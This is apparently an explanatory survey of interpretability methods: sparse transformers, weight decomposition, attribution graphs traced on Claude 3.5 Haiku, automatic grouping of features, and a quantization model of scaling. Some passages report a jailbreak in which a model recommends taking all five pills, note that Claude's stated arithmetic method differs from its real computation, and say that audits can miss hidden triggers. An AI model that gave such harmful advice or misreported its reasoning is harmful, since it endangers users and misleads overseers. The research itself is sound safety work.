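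The method needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of comparable ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to produce a frontier model. It also explains a new network rather than an existing one. In preliminary work, they trained translations between the activity of sparse and ordinary models, and changing the quotation type in a sparse model shifted an ordinary model's answer. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines what each remaining weight does instead of searching for circuits, so it also covers weights that belong to no known circuit.

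However, Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that circuits from weight-sparse models can be unfaithful even when they are small and readable. In one test, Drori invented a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time, whereas the sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she" as the next words, needed about 10 nodes.

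Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Many of the circuits failed when both names had the same gender. The full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences, so these circuits had not captured how it chooses the pronoun.

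Drori blames the method used to search for circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The replication also set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. Still, a circuit's size and its accuracy on the task used to find it are weak evidence that the full model works the same way as the circuit. The bracket prediction is stronger evidence because Gao and colleagues tested it on the full model.

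### Splitting up the weights of an existing model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in May 2026 by researchers at the company Goodfire and elsewhere, takes the second approach, looking for better units in the weights of a finished model. The team split 24 weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into 38,912 subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads from one direction in the network's activity and writes to another. The subcomponents and a small remainder add up to the original matrices. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents the model needs for each token. Training favours solutions that need few subcomponents and still pass the study's test, which removes the others in combination, fully or partly.

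About 10,000 subcomponents ended up in use, with an average of 205 per token. Together they contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the 24 original matrices, so the full list may not be much shorter than the original. A researcher studying one token at a time has less to examine, because only about 2% of the subcomponents are needed for each token. Keeping only the ones rated as needed raised the loss from 2.71 to about 2.95, a level the model had reached after 11% of its training computation.

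On "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents are enough to raise this to 0.895. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and others respond to "lost" by promoting a pronoun. When the team searched for the most damaging way to leave the other subcomponents partly in place, the probability fell below 0.0005. A graph of 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443 in a similar test. The six can produce "her", but much of what they leave out suppresses the parts of the network that favour other words.

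Even the full decomposition fails if the search for damaging combinations runs long enough. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 nats after 20 steps and 40 nats after 320. The team doesn't aim for complete robustness, because the search can also exploit interference in circuits that the input doesn't use. A failure could mean that the explanation lacks a real mechanism or that the search has just amplified noise. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether this method separates real connections from interference in a network where the interference is known. Multiplying successive subcomponents also produces virtual weights, which Turner and colleagues expect to contain similar interference.

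As a practical test, Goodfire's team edited one subcomponent by hand to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The team chose emoticons because only a few subcomponents seemed to deal with them, so the result may not extend to behaviour that depends on hundreds.

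## Attribution graphs: tracing one answer of Claude 3.5 Haiku at a time

Most of the 331 million virtual weights in the one-layer transformer play no part in any given answer. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to which others, and to the output, on one prompt. Anthropic introduced these graphs in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build and test them, often using an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

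### Building a graph

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder that stands in for all of the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active per token.

This substitute isn't accurate enough to use on its own. In a test limited to prompts that the original 18-layer model got right with less than 80% confidence, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original on 50% of them. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which supply the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's. They also hold the attention patterns and the scaling in layer normalisation fixed at their values from the real run. As in the one-layer model, adding the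 errors back guarantees an exact match with the model's output on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence for the explanation.

Holding these values fixed also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activity of the source and wₛₜ is the virtual weight between the two, summed over all routes through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. If a feature for "ends in 6" has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to another feature, it adds 1.5 to that feature's input. Besides features and error nodes, the graph contains the prompt's tokens and the likeliest output logits. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

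### The pruning rule and the completeness scores

To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other along all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where A covers direct edges, A² covers two-step paths, and so on. A node's score is its influence on the output logits, weighted by their probabilities. The researchers keep the highest-scoring nodes that together hold about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that hold about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They describe these thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the graphs readable. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a software library that builds such graphs for open models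 with up to 14 billion parameters, use 80% and 95% in their example.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features and how much of errors. The first, the replacement score, is the share of the influence on a logit that traces back to tokens rather than error nodes. Suppose a logit receives 6 from feature F, 3 from feature G and 1 from an error node. F receives 3 from a token and 1 from another error node, and G receives all its input from the same token. The replacement score is then 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 comes from the error nodes.

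The completeness score averages the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, with more weight on influential nodes, so a partly explained node gets partial credit. In the example, the shares are 0.9 for the logit, 0.75 for F and 1 for G. With weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.87.

On one real prompt, the graph from a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The graph from separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. A high score means few errors feed into the graph, but the features' labels could still be wrong.

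### Two routes to 95

The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completes with 95. To see what each feature does, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity on a grid. A diagonal stripe means the feature responds to the sum, and a regular pattern of dots means it responds to the last digits.

In the graph, one route estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. Another route finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds "the sum ends in 5". An estimate near 92 and a last digit of 5 together favour 95, because 85 and 105 are further from the estimate. (A further path carries an estimate of intermediate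 precision.)

Ameisen and colleagues call the features for pairs lookup table features, and they explain why the network needs such a step. Before the non-linearity, a feature's input is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and one that depends on the second. For any feature f, it follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

If a feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is large, so at least one term on the right must be large enough to activate the feature on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The network can detect particular pairs first and then combine them.

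Nikankin and colleagues found much the same kinds of rule, such as ranges and last digits, in the neurons of smaller models. The graph also shows how the rules connect, which their list of rule types did not. Almost none of the features represent the complete answer until the last layers.

### Groups made by hand and tests by intervention

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers grouped features into supernodes by hand. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the initial D matters for the acronym, so they form one supernode. Some groups are looser. In a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the supernode for Jordan contains features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. The researchers also tried clustering features automatically,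 but no method produced all the groups they needed.

For addition, the researchers tested the groups by setting each one to the negative of its normal activity in the real model. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the later features for the last digit but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the model does not always double the remaining digit. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the route for the last digit.

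The separation of the two routes is good evidence for the graph, though the tests are coarse. The researchers usually change a whole group of features at once and report the layer range with the largest effect. They often have to set features to negative values because setting them to zero changes the output too little, perhaps because the features capture only part of the mechanism. The tests are also almost certain to show a direct effect of one feature on the next, since the method fixes the attention patterns during the test, as it does when building the graph. They are therefore informative mainly about whether the change carries on to later features and the output as the graph predicts.

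When asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of that method. They suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic separately. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it got the answer, even though the answer is right.

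The feature for endings 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36), and the feature helps predict the final 5. When the team replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This matches the rule found on one sum, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

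### What pruning discards

A rule that keeps 80% of the influence can discard a long tail. Suppose 20 features have 4% of the influence each, and 200 others have 0.1% each. Pruning keeps the 20 and removes the 200, whose combined influence equals that of five of the features it kept. The graph of another acronym prompt shows how the tail thins out. Discarded nodes count as errors in these scores:

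| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |

The last 99 nodes raise the score by only 0.04, but, like the one-layer model's long tail, they could matter more on other prompts. The rule also uses absolute values, so a node can rank high even if its positive and negative effects on the answer cancel.

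Influence is a property of the graph and may not match what the features left after pruning can do by themselves. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, tested this on the name task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. On each prompt they kept a fixed number of transcoder features, counting a feature once for each position where it was active, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. With their basic ranking, 50 features recovered 27% of the preference in Llama-3.2-1B and 29% in Gemma-2-2B. With 200 features, they recovered 43% and 55%, and the results varied a lot between prompts. Chen and colleagues concentrate on sets of 200 or fewer because people struggle to understand larger ones.

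Some of the loss comes from ranking features one at a time. Chen and colleagues define the synergy of two features b and c as

synergy = M(b, c) − M(b) − M(c),

where M is the performance that the features recover. If each recovers 0.01 alone and the two recover 0.06 together, their synergy is 0.04. The team promoted features just below the cut-off that had high synergy with features above it. For sets of 50, this raised recovery to 30% in Llama and 34% in Gemma, but for sets of 200 it made no difference. Features whose small effects simply add up have a synergy of zero, so this method can't rescue a long tail of that kind.

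Error nodes cause a different loss, because nothing in the graph explains their activity. When a user asked in scrambled spelling for a macro that searches for passwords, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder probably does worst on unusual text like this, which people also use to try to get around a model's safeguards.

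Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this hard to quantify. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They warn that a safety audit with this method could easily miss the computation that matters, so finding nothing wrong should only slightly lower the suspicion that a model is dangerous.

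### Why the graphs left out attention

A graph with fixed attention patterns shows what information moved between tokens, but not why. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The original graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output, but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

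In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. An attention head scores each earlier position by combining the vector there, k, with the vector at the current position, q. Before the scores become an attention pattern, each one has the form

score = qᵀWk,

with a fixed matrix W. If q and k are sums of features (plus a bias and an error), multiplying out the formula gives one term for every pair of features. The largest terms show which pairs made the head attend to that position.

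For "Aunt Sally", the important heads combine a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When the team reduced the effect of the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" on the attention scores of 3 to 10% of the model's heads, Claude switched to generic aunts' names. The team needed to change fewer than half as many heads when it held the other heads' attention fixed, which suggests that other heads normally compensate, as in the Hydra effect. Attention therefore also seems to rely on overlapping heuristics.

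The team had to replace the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer to attribute each edge to particular heads. This makes the effects that pass through the MLPs nonlinear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied. The method also doesn't automatically identify what kept a head from attending elsewhere, which matters because positions compete for attention.

### From one prompt to global weights

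A graph of 36 + 59 contains only the features active on that prompt, with that prompt's attention patterns and errors. A different prompt may need a different graph even when the task is the same. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups shared between languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts to make the model say "during" and found no single feature for saying that word that was active on all of them. Combining graphs therefore requires deciding which different features do the same job.

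Another approach is to use the part of each edge that stays the same across prompts. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already separated transcoder circuits into terms that depend on the input and terms that don't. For a cross-layer transcoder, the constant part is

V = (sum of the vectors the source writes before the target's layer) · (vector the target reads).

This is a virtual weight, and the global weights suffer from interference like those of the one-layer model. Some of the largest connect features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiplied each virtual weight by the source's average activity, giving more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

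adjusted weight = V · average(aₛaₜ) / average(aₜ).

The adjustment changes a weight of 3 between features that never occur together to 0. It changes a weight of 0.1 to 0.4 if the source has an average activity of 4 when the target is active. This made the lists of connections easier to interpret, but it also moved some tiny weights to the top of the lists. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two never occur together, so the adjustment removes a connection that matters. Such connections exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress features for "can't answer".

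For arithmetic, a simpler solution was to keep only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense, and they extend the graph of 36 + 59 to other sums. For example, "say a number ending in 5" receives input from the feature for endings 6 and 9 and from the one for 7 and 8. But the interactive version for the 18-layer model has 2,931 features, and its connection weights leave out everything that passes through attention. We also can't tell from readable connections how many of the 10,000 answers the diagram would predict. Outside narrow domains like this one, the team found global connections hard to understand.

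The plots also revealed labelling errors. The researchers had concluded from examples of ordinary text alone that the feature for endings 6 and 9 meant "the sum ends in 5", since a 5 usually followed. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features related to refusals, which can't be checked against a grid of 10,000 cases.

### Whether the transcoder computes in the same way

These graphs all describe the transcoder, which can match the model's outputs using a different mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting a list, where many algorithms give the same result. He calls a substitute mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the original, and he builds a small model in which a transcoder does not.

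Ameisen and colleagues measured this for the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. They also made the same small changes inside the corrected transcoder version and the real model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of features in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

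The cross-layer design can lead a transcoder to represent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this using a toy model of Boolean logic whose true workings are known. Suppose a model gets from "Dallas" to Texas in an early layer and from Texas to Austin in a later one. A single transcoder feature for "Dallas" could write "Texas" in the early layer and "Austin" in the later one. The output would be the same, but the graph would show two parallel rules instead of a chain.

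Ameisen and colleagues count short paths as an advantage of the cross-layer transcoder. On a prompt about capital cities, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders, partly because the cross-layer transcoder merges near-identical features from successive layers. But in the graph built with separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers, and merging hides this. The cross-layer transcoder may therefore make a network look more like a collection of parallel heuristics than it is.

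Interventions on the real model can sometimes show that a chain exists. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". So Claude does use the state as an intermediate step in this case. The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", but it would look the same whether that connection was a shortcut in Claude or a product of the transcoder.

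## Grouping weak features automatically into named units

A network often spreads one role over many features, each too weak to notice. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, changed whole groups of features when they swapped Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) describe a case of this in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They tried to make the model name Facebook's founder in response to prompts about other companies' products. Amplifying all 67 features in their Facebook groups sometimes produced "Mark Zuckerberg". Amplifying only the one, three, five or ten most influential of these features never did, even at ten times the strength.

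Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that sorting a graph's features into supernodes by hand can take one to two hours. Three recent methods do it automatically, each with a different test of whether two features play the same role.

### Grouping by causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than transcoder features. For each prompt in a set, they trace which neurons contributed to the model's five most likely next tokens. They then calculate two lists of numbers for each neuron: how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activity, and how much the neuron contributed to each of the five tokens' logits.

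Let a be the cosine similarity of two neurons' first lists and c that of their second lists, with negative values set to zero. The similarity of the neurons on that prompt is the harmonic mean

similarity = 2ac / (a + c),

which is zero if either a or c is zero. The method averages this over the prompts on which both neurons appear. Spectral clustering, a standard technique for dividing items into groups with high similarity, then sorts the neurons into a number of groups that the researchers choose. Finally, language models describe what activates each group and which outputs it promotes.

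In this constructed example, three neurons respond to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas:

| Neuron | Input from "capital" | Input from "Dallas" | Effect on "Austin" | Effect on "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | +2 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | +1 | +0.5 |

A and B both get all their input from "Dallas", so a = 1. Their effects are opposite, so the method sets c to 0 and their similarity is 0. For A and C, a = 0.8 and c = 1, which gives a similarity of 0.89, so the method would group A with C and keep B separate. Grouping by input alone would put A with B. That group adds 2 − 2 = 0 to the "Austin" logit, so ablating or doubling it changes nothing, and a researcher would conclude that the group does nothing. But ablating A alone lowers the logit by 2, and ablating B alone raises it by 2.

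Arora and colleagues tested the grouping on questions about state capitals. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10 to 23% of pairs for three standard clustering methods. The formula was designed to achieve this, so the result is only a modest success. The groups also blend into one another. Their silhouette score was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a score near 0 means that members are about as close to another group as to their own. The three standard methods did worse, with none scoring above 0.02.

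Steering is a better test. The model normally answers the Dallas question with "Austin", at 96.5%. When the team ablated a group labelled "capital city first token", the answer changed to "Texas", at 93.4%, as if the model had identified the state but not its capital. Ablating the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating most of the other groups had little effect.

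The team also studied a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. In it, a user in a hurry complains about "ridiculous" advice and has forgotten which of five leftover pills to take, and the model sometimes recommends taking all five. The researchers sorted the neurons active on variants of this prompt into 20 groups. On the original prompt, ablating 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, and the rate of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised the harmful rate to 90%. Across the variants, the harmful rate correlated at −0.70 with the contribution of the "pills" group and at +0.71 with that of the "ridiculous" group, so the two groups also help explain why some wordings work better than others.

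### Grouping by responses to varied prompts

A feature that is active on the last word of "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" might detect the word "is", or it might promote the word that comes next. To find out which, Birardi and Paulo use probe prompting. A language model lists the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five probes with similar wording, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The researchers then record where each feature is most active in each probe. One feature that peaked on "is" in the original prompt was most active just before the word "capital" in a probe, so they labelled it "say capital".

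Fixed rules assign each feature a role, and the first rule that fits decides:

1. A feature detects a single token if it peaks on the same token in at least 80% of the probes and on no other.
2. It promotes a coming word if it reliably peaks on function words such as "is" and sits in layer 7 or later.
3. It represents a relation if its activity is spread across much of the text.
4. It represents a broader concept in most remaining cases.

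Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. The method leaves out features whose role or name is consistent in fewer than 60% of the probes.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to exchange one entity for another. For example, they suppressed the groups for Texas, amplified the groups for California from another graph, and checked whether the model named Sacramento. Each prompt has three kinds of group (here the city, the state and the capital), which gives seven combinations to change. For comparison, they also amplified and suppressed random features from the same layers, and the most influential features in each graph:

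| Prompts about | All three kinds, fixed strength | Best combination, tuned strength | Random features, tuned | Most influential features, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The second column overstates what someone could achieve without knowing the answer, because it reports the best of the seven combinations for each pair. The random features had only three attempts per pair, and the influential features had one. Changing the state and capital groups but not the city group for every pair gave a success rate of 43.6% for capitals at fixed strength, which is still far above both controls.

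Only the Dallas graph had human-made groups to compare with. In tests on 49 other states, the automatic groups redirected the answer to "Austin" for 40 states and the human-made groups did so for 38. The 100 most influential features worked for six states, and the human-chosen features with shuffled labels worked for none. The human-made groups amplified only about four features at a time, compared with 97 for the automatic groups.

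In an earlier version of this experiment, the 200 most influential features reached 82% of the states, as many as the automatic groups. Those features kept the automatic labels, which let the researchers choose the best combination for each state. Without the labels, the features reached 2%. Much of the method's success therefore comes from identifying which features to leave alone.

### Grouping by description

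Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group the features of Gemma-2-2B. It first describes each feature based on five texts that activate the feature and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then takes the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the three most likely next tokens, and proposes named groups. Next, it goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, assigning them to groups or leaving them ungrouped. In a final pass, it merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops irrelevant groups. The process costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features.

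The team compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model received a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the feature that belonged to the group. It succeeded for 66.6% of the human-made groups and 83.1% of the automatic ones built from the 100 most influential features, compared with 22.1% for random groups. This test favours the automatic groups because GPT-5 mini formed them from feature descriptions. The two kinds of group scored about the same, at 81.8% and 82.1%, when the task was to recognise texts that activate a group's features.

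For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". GPT-5 mini's input included the question, which could have biased it toward such a group. However, suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling them raised it.

At this cost, researchers can annotate graphs without knowing what to look for. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had another model select ten, and found two of those interesting. In one, the model predicted "Fork" after the prompt "the highway begins to follow the North". Several groups related to rivers were active, although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "of the Flathead River".

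### Families and hierarchies

Some of the weak features that these methods group may be a product of the dictionary, the set of features that a transcoder or sparse autoencoder learns. For the same network, a larger dictionary often has several narrow features in place of one broad feature from a smaller dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. If "programming" splits into "Python" and "JavaScript", a supernode for programming groups them again.

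Matryoshka dictionaries, named after nested Russian dolls, are trained so that each smaller dictionary sits inside a larger one. For example, the first 1,000 features must reconstruct the network's activity by themselves, as must the first 4,000, and so on. This is meant to keep broad features in the small inner dictionary and narrower ones in the larger dictionaries around it.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, build a hierarchy from the network's own neurons. They record the activity of an MLP's neurons on many tokens in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and look for two smaller matrices such that

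A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a group of neurons with a weight for each, and Y records how strongly each group is active on each token. Y can't contain negative numbers, so groups can only add to one another. The method keeps only the largest weights in each column of Z. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B, more than 75% of the groups responded more strongly to sentences about their labelled concept than to neutral ones. The groups also steered the models' text towards these concepts better than publicly available sparse autoencoders did.

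Applying the same method to the groups combined "JavaScript" and "Python" into "programming", the reverse of feature splitting. Groups for the days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each also had neurons that promoted or suppressed particular days. The shared neurons are better evidence than similar labels would be that the days form a family inside the network, because the neurons exist regardless of which dictionary a researcher trains. The groups still depend on the texts and on how many groups the researchers ask for.

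### Whether the network uses the groups

A group can have a convincing name without doing what the name implies. In the jailbreak study, Arora and colleagues' method labelled one group "safety refusal trigger", but doubling its activity raised the rate of harmful advice from 28% to 66%. Labels can also change from one summary to the next. The paper's tables list a different group as "western state capitals" in one place and "Montana capitals" in another.

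Ablation alone is weak evidence that a group's name is right, because any large enough disturbance can remove an answer. Birardi and Paulo found that ablating random features removed the original answer in 74 to 88% of cases, and did so more often than ablating the labelled groups for three of the four kinds of prompt. The labelled groups were clearly better than random features at producing a specific new answer, which is harder. Even so, some groups represented something other than their name. Amplifying the Kansas groups made the model produce "Hutchinson", another city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka.

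The successful swaps show that the groups contain information the network uses, but not that the network treats each group as a unit. A few of the 67 Facebook features, even at higher strength, couldn't replace the rest. This suggests that the features contribute different information rather than copies of one signal, although very strong amplification also garbles the output.

Arithmetic is the hardest case for supernodes. Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons active on 10,000 two-digit sums into 256 groups, many of which resembled the rules that Nikankin and colleagues had found. They then ablated and doubled each group in the graph for 18 + 24, one at a time, and "42" remained the top answer every time. One of the groups is active when the sum is even. Ablating it raised the probabilities of 41 and 43 to 2.8% and 1.5%, so it seems to favor even answers, but the other groups are enough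 to produce the right answer without it. Like the individual heuristics, these supernodes overlap, and no single one is necessary. Patel and colleagues also tried their method on arithmetic and found the labels too coarse to capture the known structure.

### New prompts, the number of groups and the leftovers

Individual features behaved consistently when Birardi and Paulo reworded the prompts, peaking on the same token in 85 to 98% of cases. It is less clear whether the same features appear in each graph. They report an average overlap of 0.47 for the state capitals (1 would mean identical sets) and describe this as a comparison of phrasings. But the average covers 1,225 pairs, which is the number of possible pairs of different states, so it probably measures the overlap between graphs for different states. A feature that appeared in the graphs for two states was in the same supernode in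 77% of cases and in a suitable counterpart in another 16%, such as "say Sacramento" instead of "say Austin". For books, 40% of the shared features were in unrelated supernodes, which the researchers attribute partly to the way their method matches literary names.

Researchers usually choose the number of groups. Arora and colleagues set it by hand at 64 for capitals, 20 for the jailbreak and 256 for addition. The number chosen affects how important each group appears. Suppose eight groups each add 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and the answer leads by 1.5. Ablating any one group leaves the answer unchanged. If the eight are merged into two groups of four, ablating either lowers the logit by 2 and changes the answer. A finding that no group is necessary therefore depends partly on how finely the researcher divided the network. Birardi and Paulo's four roles are also a simplification, since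 three statistical methods found between eight and 13 natural clusters in the same measurements.

All of these explanations leave out part of the graph. For the Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo's method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes, and 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output passed through grouped features, compared with 30% for the human-made groups. On the 15 reference graphs, Patel and colleagues' full method grouped about 208 of roughly 585 features per graph.

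GPT-5 mini is instructed to leave out weak or isolated features and nearly all grammatical ones. This makes the graph easier to read, but it may discard a large part of the computation. Birardi and Paulo compared the graphs for Dallas and Oakland and found that features with the same supernode in both had about half the total influence. They describe these features as mostly structural, including ones for prepositions and forms of "to be".

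GPT-5 mini also has instructions to drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted output. In a safety audit, dropping these groups could hide the features that detect a secret trigger, since they might well seem unrelated to the question.

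## The quantization model: predicting loss from the distribution of skills

A supernode covers one answer, or at most a family of similar prompts. A researcher can instead describe all of a network's skills by how often it needs each one. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of description to explain scaling laws, the regular curves along which a network's loss falls as the network grows or trains on more data. These curves are often power laws, so each doubling in size removes the same percentage of the remaining loss. This description is a statistic, like the count of paths through a residual network, but it depends on what the network has to learn.

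### Three assumptions

Michaud and colleagues call each skill a quantum, after the packets of energy in Planck's physics. A quantum is an indivisible module that does something such as retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. It isn't clear whether a heuristic would count as one. They give continuing "2534 + 7261 =" as an example of a prediction that requires a skill, but Nikankin and colleagues found that such sums are computed by thousands of neurons that implement partial rules.

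The model makes three assumptions:

1. Skills are discrete. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and its loss depends on which skills it has.
2. Networks learn the most useful skills first, so a larger network has all the skills of a smaller one and some more.
3. The frequencies with which predictions need the skills follow a power law.

The derivation also assumes that each token depends on at most one skill and that every skill reduces the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it.

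### From frequencies to loss

Number the skills from the most to the least frequently needed. The share of tokens that need the k-th skill is

pₖ = k^−(a+1) / Z,

where a is a positive number and Z makes the shares add up to 1. On these tokens, let the loss be b before the network learns the skill and c afterwards. A network with the first n skills then has an average loss of

L = c + (b − c)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …).

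The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose skill is still missing. For large n, an integral approximates it well. The integral of k^−(a+1) from n to infinity is n^−a / a, so

L − c is proportional to n^−a.

If a = 1, the frequencies fall as 1/k². The first skill serves 61% of tokens, the second 15% and the third 7%. The share of tokens whose skill is missing then shrinks as follows:

| Skills learned | Tokens whose skill is missing |
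|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 20 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 0.60% |
| 200 | 0.30% |

If the exponent a is 1, doubling the number of skills halves the remaining loss. Language models seem to improve much more slowly. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083, so doubling the number of skills removes less than 6% of the remaining loss, and halving it takes about 4,200 times as many skills. The formula also implies a very long tail of rare skills. At this exponent, a network that has learned the 10,000 most frequent skills would still lack the skill it needs for about 44% of tokens.

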